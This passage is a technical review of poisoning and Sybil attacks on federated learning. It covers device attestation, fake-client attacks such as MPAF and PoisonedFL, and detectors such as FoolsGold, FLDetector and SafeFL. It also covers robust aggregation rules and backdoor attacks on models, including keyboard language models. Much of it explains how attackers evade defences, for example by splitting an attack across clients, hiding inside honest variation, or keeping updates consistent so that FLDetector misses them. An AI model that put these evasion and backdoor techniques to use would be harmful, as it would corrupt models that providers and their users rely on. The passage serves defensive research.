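An attacker can also run many genuine phones. Bonawitz and colleagues wanted phones to take part anonymously, so they checked them with Android's attestation instead of user accounts. They wrote that this gave "some protection" against poisoning through compromised devices, but they named "content farms using uncompromised phones" as a possible threat that their design did not address. Attestation can confirm that 10,000 clients are real phones, but it doesn't show whether they are all in the same warehouse. Google (2022) also explains that it designed its system for issuing attestation keys over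 the internet so that it cannot trace a key back to the phone that requested it.

Attestation therefore makes the attacker pay for hardware but doesn't limit how much the attacker can buy. The attacker pays the phone prices in the table when attestation works, but only for the computing power needed to imitate clients if it fails or the provider doesn't use it.

*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes attesting the training itself. In its system, Sentinel, a recorder in a protected area of the client's processor logs the path the training program takes and monitors important values such as the learning rate, the model's parameters and the loaded data. The recorder signs a report that includes a number the server issued for that round, so the client can't reuse an old report. The server compares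 the log with the expected path and discards the update if they differ.

In eight backdoor tests with 100 simulated clients, Sentinel reduced the attack's success rate to zero. With FLTrust, a defence that compares updates with one computed on trusted data, the rate was as high as 49.5%. However, every attack in these tests tampered with the training program or its results on the device, which Sentinel is designed to detect. Sentinel marks the loaded data as read-only before training begins, but it can't verify that the labels were true when the client loaded them. In 2018, Fung and colleagues made the same objection to secure hardware in general, noting that an attacker can still poison a model by feeding false data to trusted code.

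Sentinel's overhead is moderate. On Raspberry Pi computers, it lengthened training by 8.7% to 20% and increased memory use by less than 1%. The server needed about 2 to 6 milliseconds to check each report. A round of 6,500 clients would therefore take at most about 41 seconds of processor time, which a provider could easily divide among several machines. The largest reports were about 119 kilobytes each, so a round would produce at most about 770 megabytes. The main obstacle is that every client needs suitable hardware and a specially adapted training program. Zhang and colleagues designed the system for military and other critical devices, whose owner can require both.

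### What fake clients can do to a model

Cao and Gong's attack, MPAF, assumes that the attacker's fake clients have already joined the system. The attacker has no real training data and knows nothing about the honest clients or the server's aggregation rule. It sees only the model that the server sends to every client it selects. The fake clients' updates all pull the shared model towards the same useless model.

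The researchers simulated 1,000 genuine clients and gave the number of fake ones as a percentage of these. With plain averaging, ten fake clients (1%) reduced the model to random guessing on all three datasets. The trimmed mean held up better, but on the Purchase data, accuracy still fell by 32% with 100 fake clients and by 49% with 250, even under the generous assumption that the server knew how many fakes were in each round and trimmed accordingly. With norm clipping added, the best accuracy on pictures of clothing was still only 68% with 100 fake clients, compared with 85% without an attack. A tighter limit on the size of updates weakened the attack but also shortened so many honest updates that the model learned less.

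Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) explain in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that MPAF is limited because its fake updates partly cancel each other out. More than 35% of the entries in a fake update changed sign from one round to the next. In their attack, PoisonedFL, the attacker chooses a random direction and keeps to it throughout training, but makes the updates smaller when the server appears to be filtering them out. Like MPAF, PoisonedFL requires no knowledge of honest clients' data or of the server's defence.

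An attacker can move the model much further by pushing in the same direction every round. If each push moves the model by a distance s, 6,000 rounds in the same direction move it by 6,000s. If the direction is random each time, most of the pushes cancel out, and the typical total is s times the square root of 6,000, or about 77s. Clipping limits the size of each push but doesn't prevent the pushes from adding up, so a consistent attacker can come close to the limit of TMS worked out earlier for T rounds of updates clipped to length S.

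Xie and colleagues used 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, so M was one sixth. Some of their experiments ran for 6,000 rounds, which puts the limit at about 1,000S. If M were 0.01%, the limit would be 0.6S, and the same strategy that ruins a model when M is one sixth could barely change it.

The table shows the model's accuracy on the Purchase data with these 240 fake clients. FLAME is a defence that groups similar models and discards suspicious groups.

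| Server's rule | No attack | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Norm clipping | 92% | 74% | 29% |
| Trimmed mean | 92% | 65% | 46% |
| Multi-Krum | 89% | 88% | 26% |
| FLTrust | 79% | 77% | 33% |
| FLAME | 88% | 88% | 72% |

Across five datasets and nine aggregation methods, PoisonedFL raised the error rate by between 16 and 91 percentage points. In 29 of the 45 combinations, the model ended up close to random guessing or worse. FLDetector, a defence that looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time, classified all the fake clients as honest because their updates were consistent. Changing the share of clients that the server sampled per round from 1% to 100% made almost no difference, according to the supplement to *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*. This fits the earlier calculation, in which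 the sample size cancels out.

Neither study shows that an attacker could get this many fake clients into a real system. Both tested at least one fake client for every 100 genuine ones, which would mean 10 million in a system with a billion genuine clients, and neither tried to pass device attestation. Shejwalkar and colleagues claimed that production systems are already robust, but they assumed that the provider blocks fake accounts, and wrote that a provider facing millions of them should improve its attestation before deploying federated learning. Cao and Gong say their results refute that claim, but the two studies are best read as measuring how much robustness depends on blocking fake accounts.

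Fake clients can also do harm without damaging the model. *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, by Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, describes an attack in which Sybils keep training from finishing. Many systems stop training once the model no longer improves. In a test with ten honest clients, five Sybils disturbed the model enough to keep training going for as long as they liked, wasting the server's and the honest clients' computing time.

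### Finding clones by their similarity

If attestation fails, the server can still look for signs that several clients have the same owner. Fung and colleagues designed a defence, FoolsGold, around the idea that Sybils working towards one goal send updates that resemble each other more than honest clients' updates do. For each pair of clients, the server adds up all the updates that each has sent and compares the two totals, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

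cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if the totals point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. FoolsGold ignores length because an attacker can easily change it, whereas changing direction makes the attack less effective. A client's weight is roughly 1 minus its highest similarity to any other client. Clients with totals of (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1, so both get a weight of 0. A client with a total of (4, −3) has a similarity of 0 to each of them, so it gets a weight of 1. The full algorithm also rescales the weights so that at least one client always has a weight of 1, and reduces the penalty for honest clients that happen to resemble a Sybil.

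FoolsGold doesn't need a limit on the share of attackers, whereas Multi-Krum fails once Sybils exceed about a third of the clients. In one test with only ten honest clients, FoolsGold stopped 990 Sybils from making a model classify 1s as 7s. With FoolsGold, adding more identical Sybils gives the server more evidence against them.

The method is weak against a lone attacker, whose updates don't resemble any other client's. Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with a defence such as Multi-Krum, which can remove a few outliers.

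FoolsGold can also penalize honest clients with similar data. In a test on records of network intrusions, it wrongly treated an honest client as working with the attacker. But on handwritten digits and faces, it kept the attack's success below 1% even when all ten honest clients drew on the same mix of data, because each trained on different random batches. Ten clients form only 45 pairs, though, while 6,500 form about 21 million, which makes it much more likely that some honest clients will look like clones by chance.

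FoolsGold also requires a lot of computation when there are many clients, because it compares every pair. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the computation grows with the square of the number of clients and that the server needs memory for all their models. The original program took less than 1.5 seconds for 50 clients. If the time grew in proportion to the number of pairs, 6,500 clients would take about seven hours per round. However, Fung and colleagues had not optimised their program, and they mention faster methods.

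An attacker can also vary the updates its Sybils send. Fung and colleagues tested Sybils that add different noise to each update, chosen to cancel out when the server combines the updates. The noise defeated FoolsGold when FoolsGold compared all the model's parameters, but not when it compared only those that matter most to the model's output. A more careful attacker can measure how similar its own Sybils are and send poisoned updates only when the similarity is low. In one test, an attacker who kept the similarity below 0.01 needed at least ten Sybils for each honest client with opposing data. Without FoolsGold, slightly more than one would have been enough. Needing ten times as many Sybils matters much less to an attacker who can create clients with a program than to one who pays $25 per phone.

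The main test of PoisonedFL covered eight defences, but not FoolsGold. In PoisonedFL's basic form, all the fake clients push the model in one direction, which is the pattern FoolsGold is designed to detect. However, Xie and colleagues also built a version that changes part of the direction at random in each round. This version evaded a detector they had designed to catch consistent clients, and was only slightly less effective. FoolsGold would also need access to each client's individual updates and a way to identify returning clients, since it compares their whole histories.

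## Why the server cannot follow individual clients over time

The client histories that FoolsGold compares are easy to collect in a network of hospitals, where the same few members report in every round. In large phone systems the server usually can't collect them, partly because the designers wanted to protect users' privacy and partly because most phones take part too rarely to build a history.

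### Google's design in 2019

Bonawitz and colleagues describe a system that served about 10 million active phones a day. A phone that is ready to train connects to the server and sends the name of its population. According to *Applied Federated Learning* (2018), which describes an early Gboard model, the phone sends nothing that could identify it or its user.

The server picks phones by reservoir sampling, a way of drawing a random sample from a stream of unknown length. To pick 300 phones, it starts with the first 300 that connect. It adds the 301st with probability 300/301, the 302nd with probability 300/302, and so on, and each phone it adds replaces a randomly chosen one. Every phone that connects has the same chance of being in the final sample, and the server doesn't need a list of phones or a record of earlier rounds. This works well when millions of phones come and go, but a phone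 that sent a strange update yesterday is as likely to be picked today as any other phone that connects.

The programs that add up the updates hold them in memory and write nothing to disk until they have combined the whole round. This makes the system faster and leaves no logs of individual updates for an intruder in the data centre to steal. It also means the provider has no earlier updates to compare a new one with.

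Google logs technical data, such as phone models, errors and the steps of each training session, but no personal information. On average, 6% to 10% of the chosen phones drop out, so the server typically picks 130% of the number it needs and closes the round once enough have reported. To get 300 updates, it would pick 390 phones, of which about 23 to 39 would drop out and another 51 to 67 would finish too late. In one population, 75% of training sessions ended in an accepted update, 22% in an update that came too late and 2% in an interruption.

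An attacker can therefore skip rounds without looking unusual. It also has a small advantage in getting updates accepted, because a client that sends a prepared update without training will almost always report on time. If honest phones succeed in 75% of their sessions and the attacker's phones succeed in all of theirs, the attacker's share of accepted updates is about a third larger than its share of the phones picked.

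### What has changed since

Google later described stricter limits on identifiers. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) states that the attestation token a phone sends contains no device identifier. The service uses the token only to check that the client is genuine. It discards the token and the phone's IP address before combining the updates, and its operating logs contain no lasting device identifiers.

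Google enforces these rules mainly through access controls and code review. Every phone has to reveal an IP address to connect, so a provider could keep some record of returning phones. Recording what the phones sent is becoming harder. Daly and colleagues wrote in 2024 that cryptography and trusted hardware can now hide individual updates from the provider itself.

Meta's system can run without rounds. *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen et al., 2022) describes how each phone downloads the model, trains it and uploads an update at its own pace, while the server changes the model whenever it has received a set number of updates. Up to 10% of phones drop out, similar to the rate at Google. To make selection fair, software on each phone records when it last took part, so the participation history is stored on the device that an attacker would control. Updates that arrive together may also come from different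 versions of the model, which makes them harder to compare.

In Google's newest system, which trains on encrypted uploads, the operators can see which uploads the secure hardware uses in each round but not what they contain (Daly et al., 2026). The training program can tell uploads apart, so it could in principle follow one upload's effect over several rounds. However, an upload contains the same data every time, so following it would not show how a client's behaviour changes. The researchers are also considering ways to hide from the operators which uploads each round uses, to strengthen the privacy guarantee.

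### How often the same client reports

Even a server that recognised every phone would see most of them very rarely. With T rounds of n updates each, the average is Tn/N reports per client. Bonawitz and colleagues mention a Gboard model for predicting the next word that trained for 3,000 rounds over five days on data from 1.5 million users. With the usual few hundred phones per round, say 300 to 500, there would be 900,000 to 1.5 million reports, or 0.6 to 1 per user. (If all 1.5 million users contributed, the average must have been at least 500 per round.)

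If the server picks clients at random and each client reports once on average, about 37% of clients never report, 37% report once and 26% report more than once. The chance that a given client reports ten times or more is about one in nine million, so probably none of 1.5 million clients would report that often.

The table compares this model with Google's Japanese keyboard model (counting only the phones that contributed to it) and with a network of 50 organisations that all report in every round.

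| System | Clients | Updates per round | Rounds | Reports per client | Rounds for ten reports per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 organisations | 50 | 50 | 500 | 500 | 10 |
| Early Gboard model | 1.5 million | 500 | 3,000 | 1 | 30,000 |
| Japanese Gboard model | 8.5 million | 6,500 | 3,000 | 2.3 | 13,000 |

Adding clients makes each one harder to judge but also less influential. If the server clips updates to length S and averages them, one client's reports can move the model by at most TS/N on average. This limit falls as N grows, at the same rate as the number of reports per client, but it gives little protection against an attacker who controls many clients. An attacker with 150 of the 1.5 million phones would send about 150 malicious updates, about 95 of them from phones that had never reported before, whereas a malicious organisation in the network of 50 would have to send all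 500 of its updates under its own name.

### Limits that the phone enforces

Providers have each phone report only a few times, at long intervals, to limit the noise they must add to guarantee differential privacy. The noise must hide any one client's contribution, and a client that contributes more often takes more noise to hide.

The server can't go through the phones in a fixed order because it doesn't control when they are available, as *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) points out. A more practical rule is to require a minimum number of rounds between reports from the same phone.

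Gboard enforced this rule on the phone itself. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a timer that makes a phone ineligible for a set period after it takes part. The table shows four of the paper's next-word prediction models, each trained with at least 6,500 phones per round.

| Language | Estimated population | Rounds | Timer | Most reports per phone | Fewest rounds between reports |
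|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 530 | 48 hours | 8 | 54 |
| German (Germany) | 3.24 million | 930 | 48 hours | 4 | 212 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 4.21 million | 1,900 | 144 hours | 3 | 526 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 144 hours | 3 | 909 |

According to Daly and colleagues' 2026 paper, Google calculated limits like those in the last two columns from the length of the timer and the times at which rounds finished, without counting any phone's reports.

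A timer on the phone is a reasonable way to protect privacy, because honest users have no reason to bypass it. Xu and colleagues state that their guarantee covers "well-behaved clients". An attacker who can alter the phone's software without failing attestation can bypass the timer.

Suppose the server picks 6,500 phones from 100,000 that are ready in each of 3,000 rounds, spread over 38 days. With a 144-hour timer between reports, an honest phone can report at most seven times. A malicious phone that is always ready and ignores the timer would be picked in 6.5% of the rounds, or about 195. If the server could recognise phones, this one would stand out at once. Without identifiers, the server cannot distinguish its 195 reports from single reports by 195 phones.

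Google's newest system moves the schedule off the phone, so an attacker can't change it from there. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, the old system let a phone report up to eight times, at least 561 rounds apart. The new one used each upload at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. Because the schedule applies to each upload separately, an attacker who managed to upload several times from one phone would still gain influence.

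### Predicting a client's next update

Some detectors look for attackers using records that phone systems lack. In *FLDetector* (2022), the server predicts each client's update and, according to *FedRecover* (2022), flags clients whose updates differ from the prediction over several rounds.

The prediction starts from the client's previous update and corrects it for the change in the shared model:

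predicted u(t) = u(t−1) + H · (w(t) − w(t−1))

Here u(t−1) is the client's previous update, w is the shared model, and H is an estimate of how updates change as the model changes. In the earlier example with one parameter, client A sent +0.3 and the parameter rose from 2.0 to 2.15. If H is −1, the server predicts that A will send 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15 next. An update of 0.16 would differ from the prediction by 0.01, and an update of −0.3 would differ by 0.45.

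*FedSECA* (2024) describes the remaining steps of FLDetector, which it compares with a new defence. The server averages each client's prediction errors over the last ten rounds to get a suspicion score. It then tests statistically whether the scores form more than one group. If they do, it splits the clients into two groups and accepts only the group with the lower scores.

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested FLDetector on five image datasets with 100 to 400 clients, 30% of them malicious. By default, every client took part in every round. Across six kinds of attack, FLDetector classified between 69% and 100% of clients correctly. With no attackers present, it classified only 52% to 68% correctly, which means it flagged at least a third of the honest clients as malicious on most datasets.

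Even the figures under attack are less impressive than they look, because a detector that called everybody honest would be right about 70% of clients. In one test FLDetector scored exactly 70% and apparently missed every attacker. (The paper's table gives this as a 100% false-alarm rate with no missed attackers, but that would make the accuracy 30%. The two error columns seem to be swapped throughout, since the accuracy figures fit only if they are.)

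*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also found that FLDetector often failed to identify malicious clients, and attributed this to differences between honest clients' data. FLDetector uses the same H for every client, even though clients with different data respond differently as the model changes. *FedRecover* tried using a shared H to repair a poisoned model and found that the repaired model could be little better than random guessing. An attacker can also deliberately send consistent updates, which is how PoisonedFL got all its fake clients past FLDetector.

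These results were obtained with complete histories. In a phone system, almost no client would send the ten reports needed to fill the window. The prediction would also have to cover a much longer gap. A phone training the Brazilian model waited at least 909 rounds between reports. In that time the model could change a great deal, and the phone's owner had at least six days to type new text. A large prediction error would then be weak evidence that the client was dishonest.

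### Short and long histories

*Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (Gupta, Luo and colleagues, 2022) proposes a detector called MUD-HoG that needs fewer reports. For each client, the server stores the last three updates and the sum of all earlier ones. The average of the last three is the short history, which smooths out random variation. The sum is the long history, which shows the direction in which the client has been pushing the model.

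The server first takes the median of all the short histories and removes clients whose short history points more than 90 degrees away from it, since they have probably reversed their updates. It then groups the remaining short histories to find clients that add random noise. Next, it divides the long histories into two groups and treats the clients in the smaller group as attackers with a specific target, such as making the model read 1s as 7s. Finally, it looks for honest clients with poor data, such as blurred photos, and halves their weight instead of excluding them.

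The experiments used 40 clients over 40 rounds, with up to 19 malicious clients. As the malicious share rose from 12.5% to 47.5%, the model's accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. In a test with 11 malicious clients, MUD-HoG had detected every type of attacker by the sixth round. It makes a final decision about a client only after flagging it in two consecutive rounds, so it cannot do so before the fourth round.

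In the tests, malicious clients are in the minority and attack in every round, and none of them uses a backdoor with a hidden trigger. Gupta and colleagues expect the long history to expose attackers who behave honestly some of the time, but the tests don't include such attackers.

For the early Gboard model, collecting four reports per client would have taken about 12,000 rounds, four times as long as the training itself. Storage would be less of a problem. The model had about 1.4 million parameters, so at four bytes each, four reports come to about 22 megabytes per client and 34 terabytes for 1.5 million users. A large company could store that much, but doing so would create the log of individual updates that Google designed its system to avoid.

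### Using the history of the model instead

SafeFL, the detector that Dou and colleagues propose, doesn't need to recognise individual clients because it uses the history of the shared model. For the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server groups the clients' models by similarity, averages only the largest group and saves the result. It then creates 100 artificial training examples and adjusts them until training a saved model on them produces roughly the model saved 15 rounds later. The examples only have to make honest and malicious models perform differently, so they needn't resemble any client's data.

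In every later round, the server measures the error of each client's model on the artificial examples. One version of SafeFL groups the models by error and accepts the largest group. In the same tests as FLDetector, it classified 94% to 100% of clients correctly, including when there were no attackers.

Another version accepts only clients whose error is no higher than the median. This rule should reject about half the clients in every round, yet the paper reports that it classified 92% to 99% of clients correctly when all were honest, which is hard to explain.

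SafeFL is better suited to phones because it can evaluate a client that participates only once. The server stores a few dozen models, regardless of the number of clients. The server ignores a suspicious client only for the current round, since a permanent ban could exclude honest clients.

But SafeFL still needs access to each client's individual model, which secure aggregation prevents. It also relies on honest clients forming the largest group while the server is saving its first models. With partial participation, this has to hold in each early sample, so a small sample with many attackers could corrupt the examples used for the rest of training. The main tests avoid this risk because every client takes part in every round.

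### Reputation scores

A server could also remember only its verdicts. *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2023) lists methods that compare clients' models and exclude a client whose contribution is very poor. A reputation score carries such judgements from one round to the next. A simple version is

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × quality of the latest update

where quality runs from 0 to 1. Suppose new clients start at 0.5 and the server excludes anyone below 0.3. A client whose updates all rate 0 falls to 0.295 after the fifth. An attacker who switches to a new identity after four bad updates starts again at 0.5 and never gets excluded. One who first behaves well enough to reach a score near 1 can send 12 bad updates before falling below the limit.

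Starting newcomers below the limit would stop this, but they would then need another way to earn trust. In a phone system where each client sends about one report, nearly every client is a newcomer. The server would have to either exclude most honest phones or trust newcomers, and if it trusted newcomers, the scores would make almost no difference.

The scores also need an identifier that lasts from one report to the next. A random number stored on the phone would be enough to link reports, but an attacker could get a new one by reinstalling the app. An identifier tied to the phone's hardware would be harder to replace, so the attacker might have to buy another $25 phone to get a new one. But a hardware identifier would also let the provider follow honest users, which Google tried to prevent when it made its attestation keys untraceable.

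Linking a client's updates over time reduces the user's privacy even if nobody knows the user's name. If a phone helps train a simple word model, a server that linked its updates could collect the words they reveal over weeks, and together these might identify the person. Secure aggregation would hide the words, but it would also hide the individual updates that the server needs to calculate a score.

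Organisations avoid most of these problems. A hospital already takes part under its own name, so a score doesn't reveal its identity, and it can't reset that score without persuading the other members to readmit it. With 50 members reporting in every round, the server would need only five rounds to exclude a member whose updates all rated 0.

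## How a malicious update passes for an honest one

A server that keeps no client histories has to judge each update against the others in the same round. This is difficult because honest clients have different data, so their updates differ too. Someone who types mostly about football pushes a keyboard model in a different direction from someone who types about chemistry, and someone who writes in two languages may send an update unlike either. A detector strict enough to reject every unusual update would reject these honest updates too. It therefore has to tolerate as much variation as honest clients produce, and an attacker can hide a malicious update within that range.

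In *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025) measured this variation as the angle between updates. They divided a set of handwritten characters among 3,400 simulated clients. In some runs every client had a similar mix of characters, and in others each client had mostly just a few characters. The more the mixes differed, the wider the angles between honest updates.

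Wide angles also weaken the honest clients' resistance, because their updates partly cancel out in the average. Suppose the server scales all n updates in a round to the same length. The m malicious ones all point in one direction, and the honest ones pull against it with an average cosine of c, where 1 means directly opposite and 0 means at a right angle. The malicious updates win the round if m > (n − m)c, so their share M of the round has to satisfy

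M > c / (1 + c)

The attacker needs a third of the clients if c is 0.5, 9% if c is 0.1, and 1% if c is 0.01. Lai and colleagues derive a similar formula, but they replace the cosine with an approximation that is poor near right angles. At 80 degrees, their formula gives 2.5% of clients, while the exact cosine gives about 15%.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Robust aggregation rules try to limit outliers without deciding who is honest. Write uᵢⱼ for the value of parameter j in client i's update. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter:

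resultⱼ = median(u₁ⱼ, …, uₙⱼ)

The trimmed mean drops the m highest and m lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest:

resultⱼ = (sum of the n − 2m middle values) / (n − 2m)

Krum compares whole updates. It gives each client a score and uses the update with the lowest score as the result:

score(i) = sum of ‖uᵢ − uₖ‖² over the n − m − 2 updates uₖ nearest to uᵢ

Suppose four honest clients send 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for a single parameter, and an attacker sends 10. The plain average is 2.22. The median is 0.3, the trimmed mean is 0.33 and Krum picks 0.2, all close to 0.275, the average of the four honest values.

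The guarantees for these rules assume that honest clients are alike. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), which analyses the median and the trimmed mean, assumes that all data come from one distribution and that each machine gets an equal, random share. Krum's proof also treats honest updates as independent draws from one distribution, and it requires at least 2m + 3 clients to tolerate m malicious ones. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* that the server needs an estimate of m for Krum and the trimmed mean but not for the median. They know of no rule that suits every situation.

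Phones don't meet these assumptions. Suppose 60 honest clients write only English and send 0 for some parameter, while 40 also write French and send 1. The average is 0.4 but the median is 0, so the median doesn't reflect the 40 French writers even when nobody is attacking. If 21 attackers join and send 1, just as the honest French writers do, the median changes from 0 to 1, while the average moves from 0.40 to 0.50.

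In their 2024 paper on sampling, Allouah and colleagues use a general definition of a robust rule, which requires the squared distance between the rule's result and the honest average to be at most κ (kappa) times the average squared distance of honest updates from that average. A rule can therefore satisfy the definition and still give a result far from the honest average if honest updates vary widely.

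### Why many parameters favour the attacker

Suppose a model has a million parameters, and the honest values for each parameter vary independently around their mean with a standard deviation of 1. An honest update then lies about √1,000,000 = 1,000 from the mean. A malicious update that equals the mean plus a shift of 0.5 in every parameter lies only 500 from it. The malicious update is about 1,118 from a typical honest update, while two honest updates are about 1,414 apart. Krum would choose the malicious update because it is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other.

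*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) points out that the distance between two updates doesn't reveal whether they differ slightly in every parameter or greatly in one. In a model with a million parameters, changing one parameter by 500 produces the same Euclidean distance as changing all of them by 0.5. The paper's attack concentrates the change in one parameter, and the size of the change that rules such as Krum will accept grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of parameters. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) shows that small changes to many parameters can also do serious damage.

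A shift of 0.5 is smaller than the ordinary variation between clients, but it points the same way in every round. Under plain averaging, the shift and the honest variation in each parameter grow as follows over T rounds:

malicious shift = 0.5 · T · m/n

typical honest variation = √(T(n − m)) / n

With m malicious clients among n, the shift overtakes the variation after T = 4(n − m)/m² rounds. That is about 4 rounds for 10 malicious clients among 100, and about 4,000 for one among 1,000.

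If the share of attackers stays fixed, a larger sample shortens this time. With 1% of clients malicious, it falls from about 400 rounds for a sample of 100 to about 4 for a sample of 10,000. The attackers' push is 0.005 per round in both cases, but the larger sample averages out more of the variation among honest updates.

This calculation leaves out how honest clients' updates change in response to the attack. As the attacker moves the model away from a good solution, honest updates start to point back towards that solution, so the shift need not keep growing. The calculation also doesn't account for how the honest values of different parameters vary together in a real model.

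The server could in principle detect the malicious update by checking the exact direction in which it pushes, where it lies 500 standard deviations from the mean, but the server doesn't have that direction. Yue and colleagues describe a defence called Divide and Conquer that finds the direction in which updates differ most and removes those that lie furthest along it. But when clients' data differ, this direction might reflect an honest difference, such as that between French and English writers.

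### What small shifts do to each rule

Baruch and colleagues tested their attack on 51 clients whose data came from the same distribution, so the attackers could hide only in the random variation of training. In the test on small photographs (CIFAR10), 20% of the clients were malicious and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. The model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack.

The table includes Bulyan, a rule that El Mhamdi and colleagues designed to fix Krum's weakness. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select n − 2m updates, then, for each parameter, averages the selected values closest to the median. The middle column shows how many standard deviations the attack should move each parameter if honest values follow a bell curve and there are many clients. The accuracies are calculated from the relative losses that Baruch and colleagues report.

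| Rule | Expected shift | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.2 | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5 | 33% |
| Bulyan | Up to 0.8 | 29% |
| Krum | 1.0 | 20% |

The rules designed to resist attackers did worse than plain averaging because each discards honest updates. Averaging gives the attackers only their 20% share of the weight. Krum gives one update all the weight, and here that update is usually malicious. Bulyan's first stage keeps 31 of the 51 updates, and if those include all ten malicious ones, the attackers' share rises to 32%.

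Plain averaging still needs norm clipping to stop enormous updates, and clipping doesn't affect those shorter than the limit.

Baruch and colleagues write that an attacker can shift parameters further as the number of clients grows, because a larger group contains honest clients with more extreme updates to hide behind. However, their calculation keeps the attackers just short of a majority, so the attackers' share grows too. In their example, 24 of 50 clients are malicious (48%). With 1,000 clients, 499 would have to be malicious (49.9%) for the attackers to be equally close to a majority.

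If the share of malicious clients is fixed, how far they can shift the result hardly depends on the total number of clients. When honest values follow a bell curve, attackers can move the median by about 0.013 standard deviations with 1% of the clients, 0.14 with 10% and 1.8 with 48%. Small shifts are therefore very effective for an attacker who controls a large share of the clients, but much less so with a small share.

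### Why backdoors are harder to see

Accuracy tests that reveal an untargeted attack can miss a backdoor, because a backdoor changes few of the model's answers. If it targets one input in 10,000 and works every time, it lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

Baruch and colleagues also planted a backdoor meant to make the model assign any photo with a bright square in one corner to a single class. When 24% of clients were malicious and the server used the trimmed mean, the backdoor worked on 80.7% of such photos, and accuracy on ordinary photos fell from 59.6% to 55.6%. An operator who didn't know what accuracy to expect might not notice the drop. With plain averaging, the backdoor worked only 7.3% of the time, but a stronger version of the attack, tested on handwritten digits, succeeded every time against averaging.

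*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) describes backdoors that affect real inputs honest clients rarely have. One made a classifier label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and another made it read an unusual handwritten style of 7 as a 1. Honest clients had plenty of planes and 7s but almost none of these particular kinds, so few of their updates counteracted the backdoor. Wang and colleagues found that 0.5% to 1% of clients were enough to plant such backdoors, and that the attacks could get past norm clipping, Krum and Multi-Krum.

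A backdoor may also need only a small change to the model. Wang and colleagues prove that if slightly altered inputs can fool a model, then under mild conditions slightly altered parameters can give it a backdoor. The parameter change needed is at most a constant times the input change, although the constant depends on the model and the data.

Wang and colleagues also show that inspecting the finished model can't reliably reveal a backdoor. They prove that detecting one is NP-hard by a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions. A network can encode the list and misbehave only on inputs that satisfy every condition. A fast method that detected every backdoor would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists consider impossible. This result concerns the worst case, so a particular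 backdoor may still be easy to find. But they also argue that gradient-based searches are unlikely to find a backdoor that affects only extremely rare inputs.

Wang and colleagues found that attempts to exclude attackers through stricter filtering also excluded honest clients with diverse data. These may be the only clients that could correct the model on unusual names, clothes or handwriting, so excluding them can make it easier to plant a backdoor in those areas.

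### Dividing an attack among clients

The average depends only on the sum of the updates, so an attacker can split one large change across several updates of ordinary size. In the model with a million parameters, a single update that shifts every parameter by 5 would lie 5,000 from the mean, five times as far as an honest update. Ten clients that each shift every parameter by 0.5 have the same effect on the average. Each of their updates lies only 500 from the mean, so a server that examines updates one at a time has no reason to reject any of them.

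An attacker can also split a backdoor's trigger among clients. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Neves, 2025) cites an attack in which each malicious client trains the model on only one piece of a trigger pattern. The model responds as the attacker wants when an input contains the complete pattern, even though no client has trained on the complete pattern.

Dividing an attack doesn't get around the clipping limit of mS/n. The attacker needs more clients or more rounds to stay inconspicuous, and FoolsGold may detect the clients if their updates are similar.

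### Tests with thousands of clients

In CollaPois, a coordinated attack by Lai and colleagues, the attacker prepares one model with a backdoor, and every compromised client pulls the shared model towards it by a slightly different amount. The malicious updates therefore point towards the same target, while honest updates point in different directions.

The researchers simulated 5,600 clients with about a million short texts labelled by sentiment, and 3,400 clients with 805,263 handwritten characters. The server sampled 1% of clients per round, and the attacker controlled 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of all clients. Statistical tests showed no significant difference between malicious and honest updates in their angles, variance or distribution. A rule that discards anything more than three standard deviations from the mean caught a malicious update only 3.5% of the time.

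That rule would also flag about 0.3% of honest updates if they followed a bell curve. With 1% of clients malicious, about seven out of eight flagged updates would then be honest.

Lai and colleagues report results for individual clients because an average can hide large differences. With 0.5% of clients compromised, which is 28 clients in the text system, the backdoor worked 86% of the time for the quarter of honest clients it affected most. In one test on handwritten characters, where the server clipped updates and added noise, its success depended on how closely a client's data matched the attacker's:

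| Honest clients, from most to least affected | Similarity to the attacker's data | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.95 | 98% |
| Next 24% | 0.91 | 67% |
| Next 25% | 0.90 | 58% |
| Bottom half | 0.85 | 32% |

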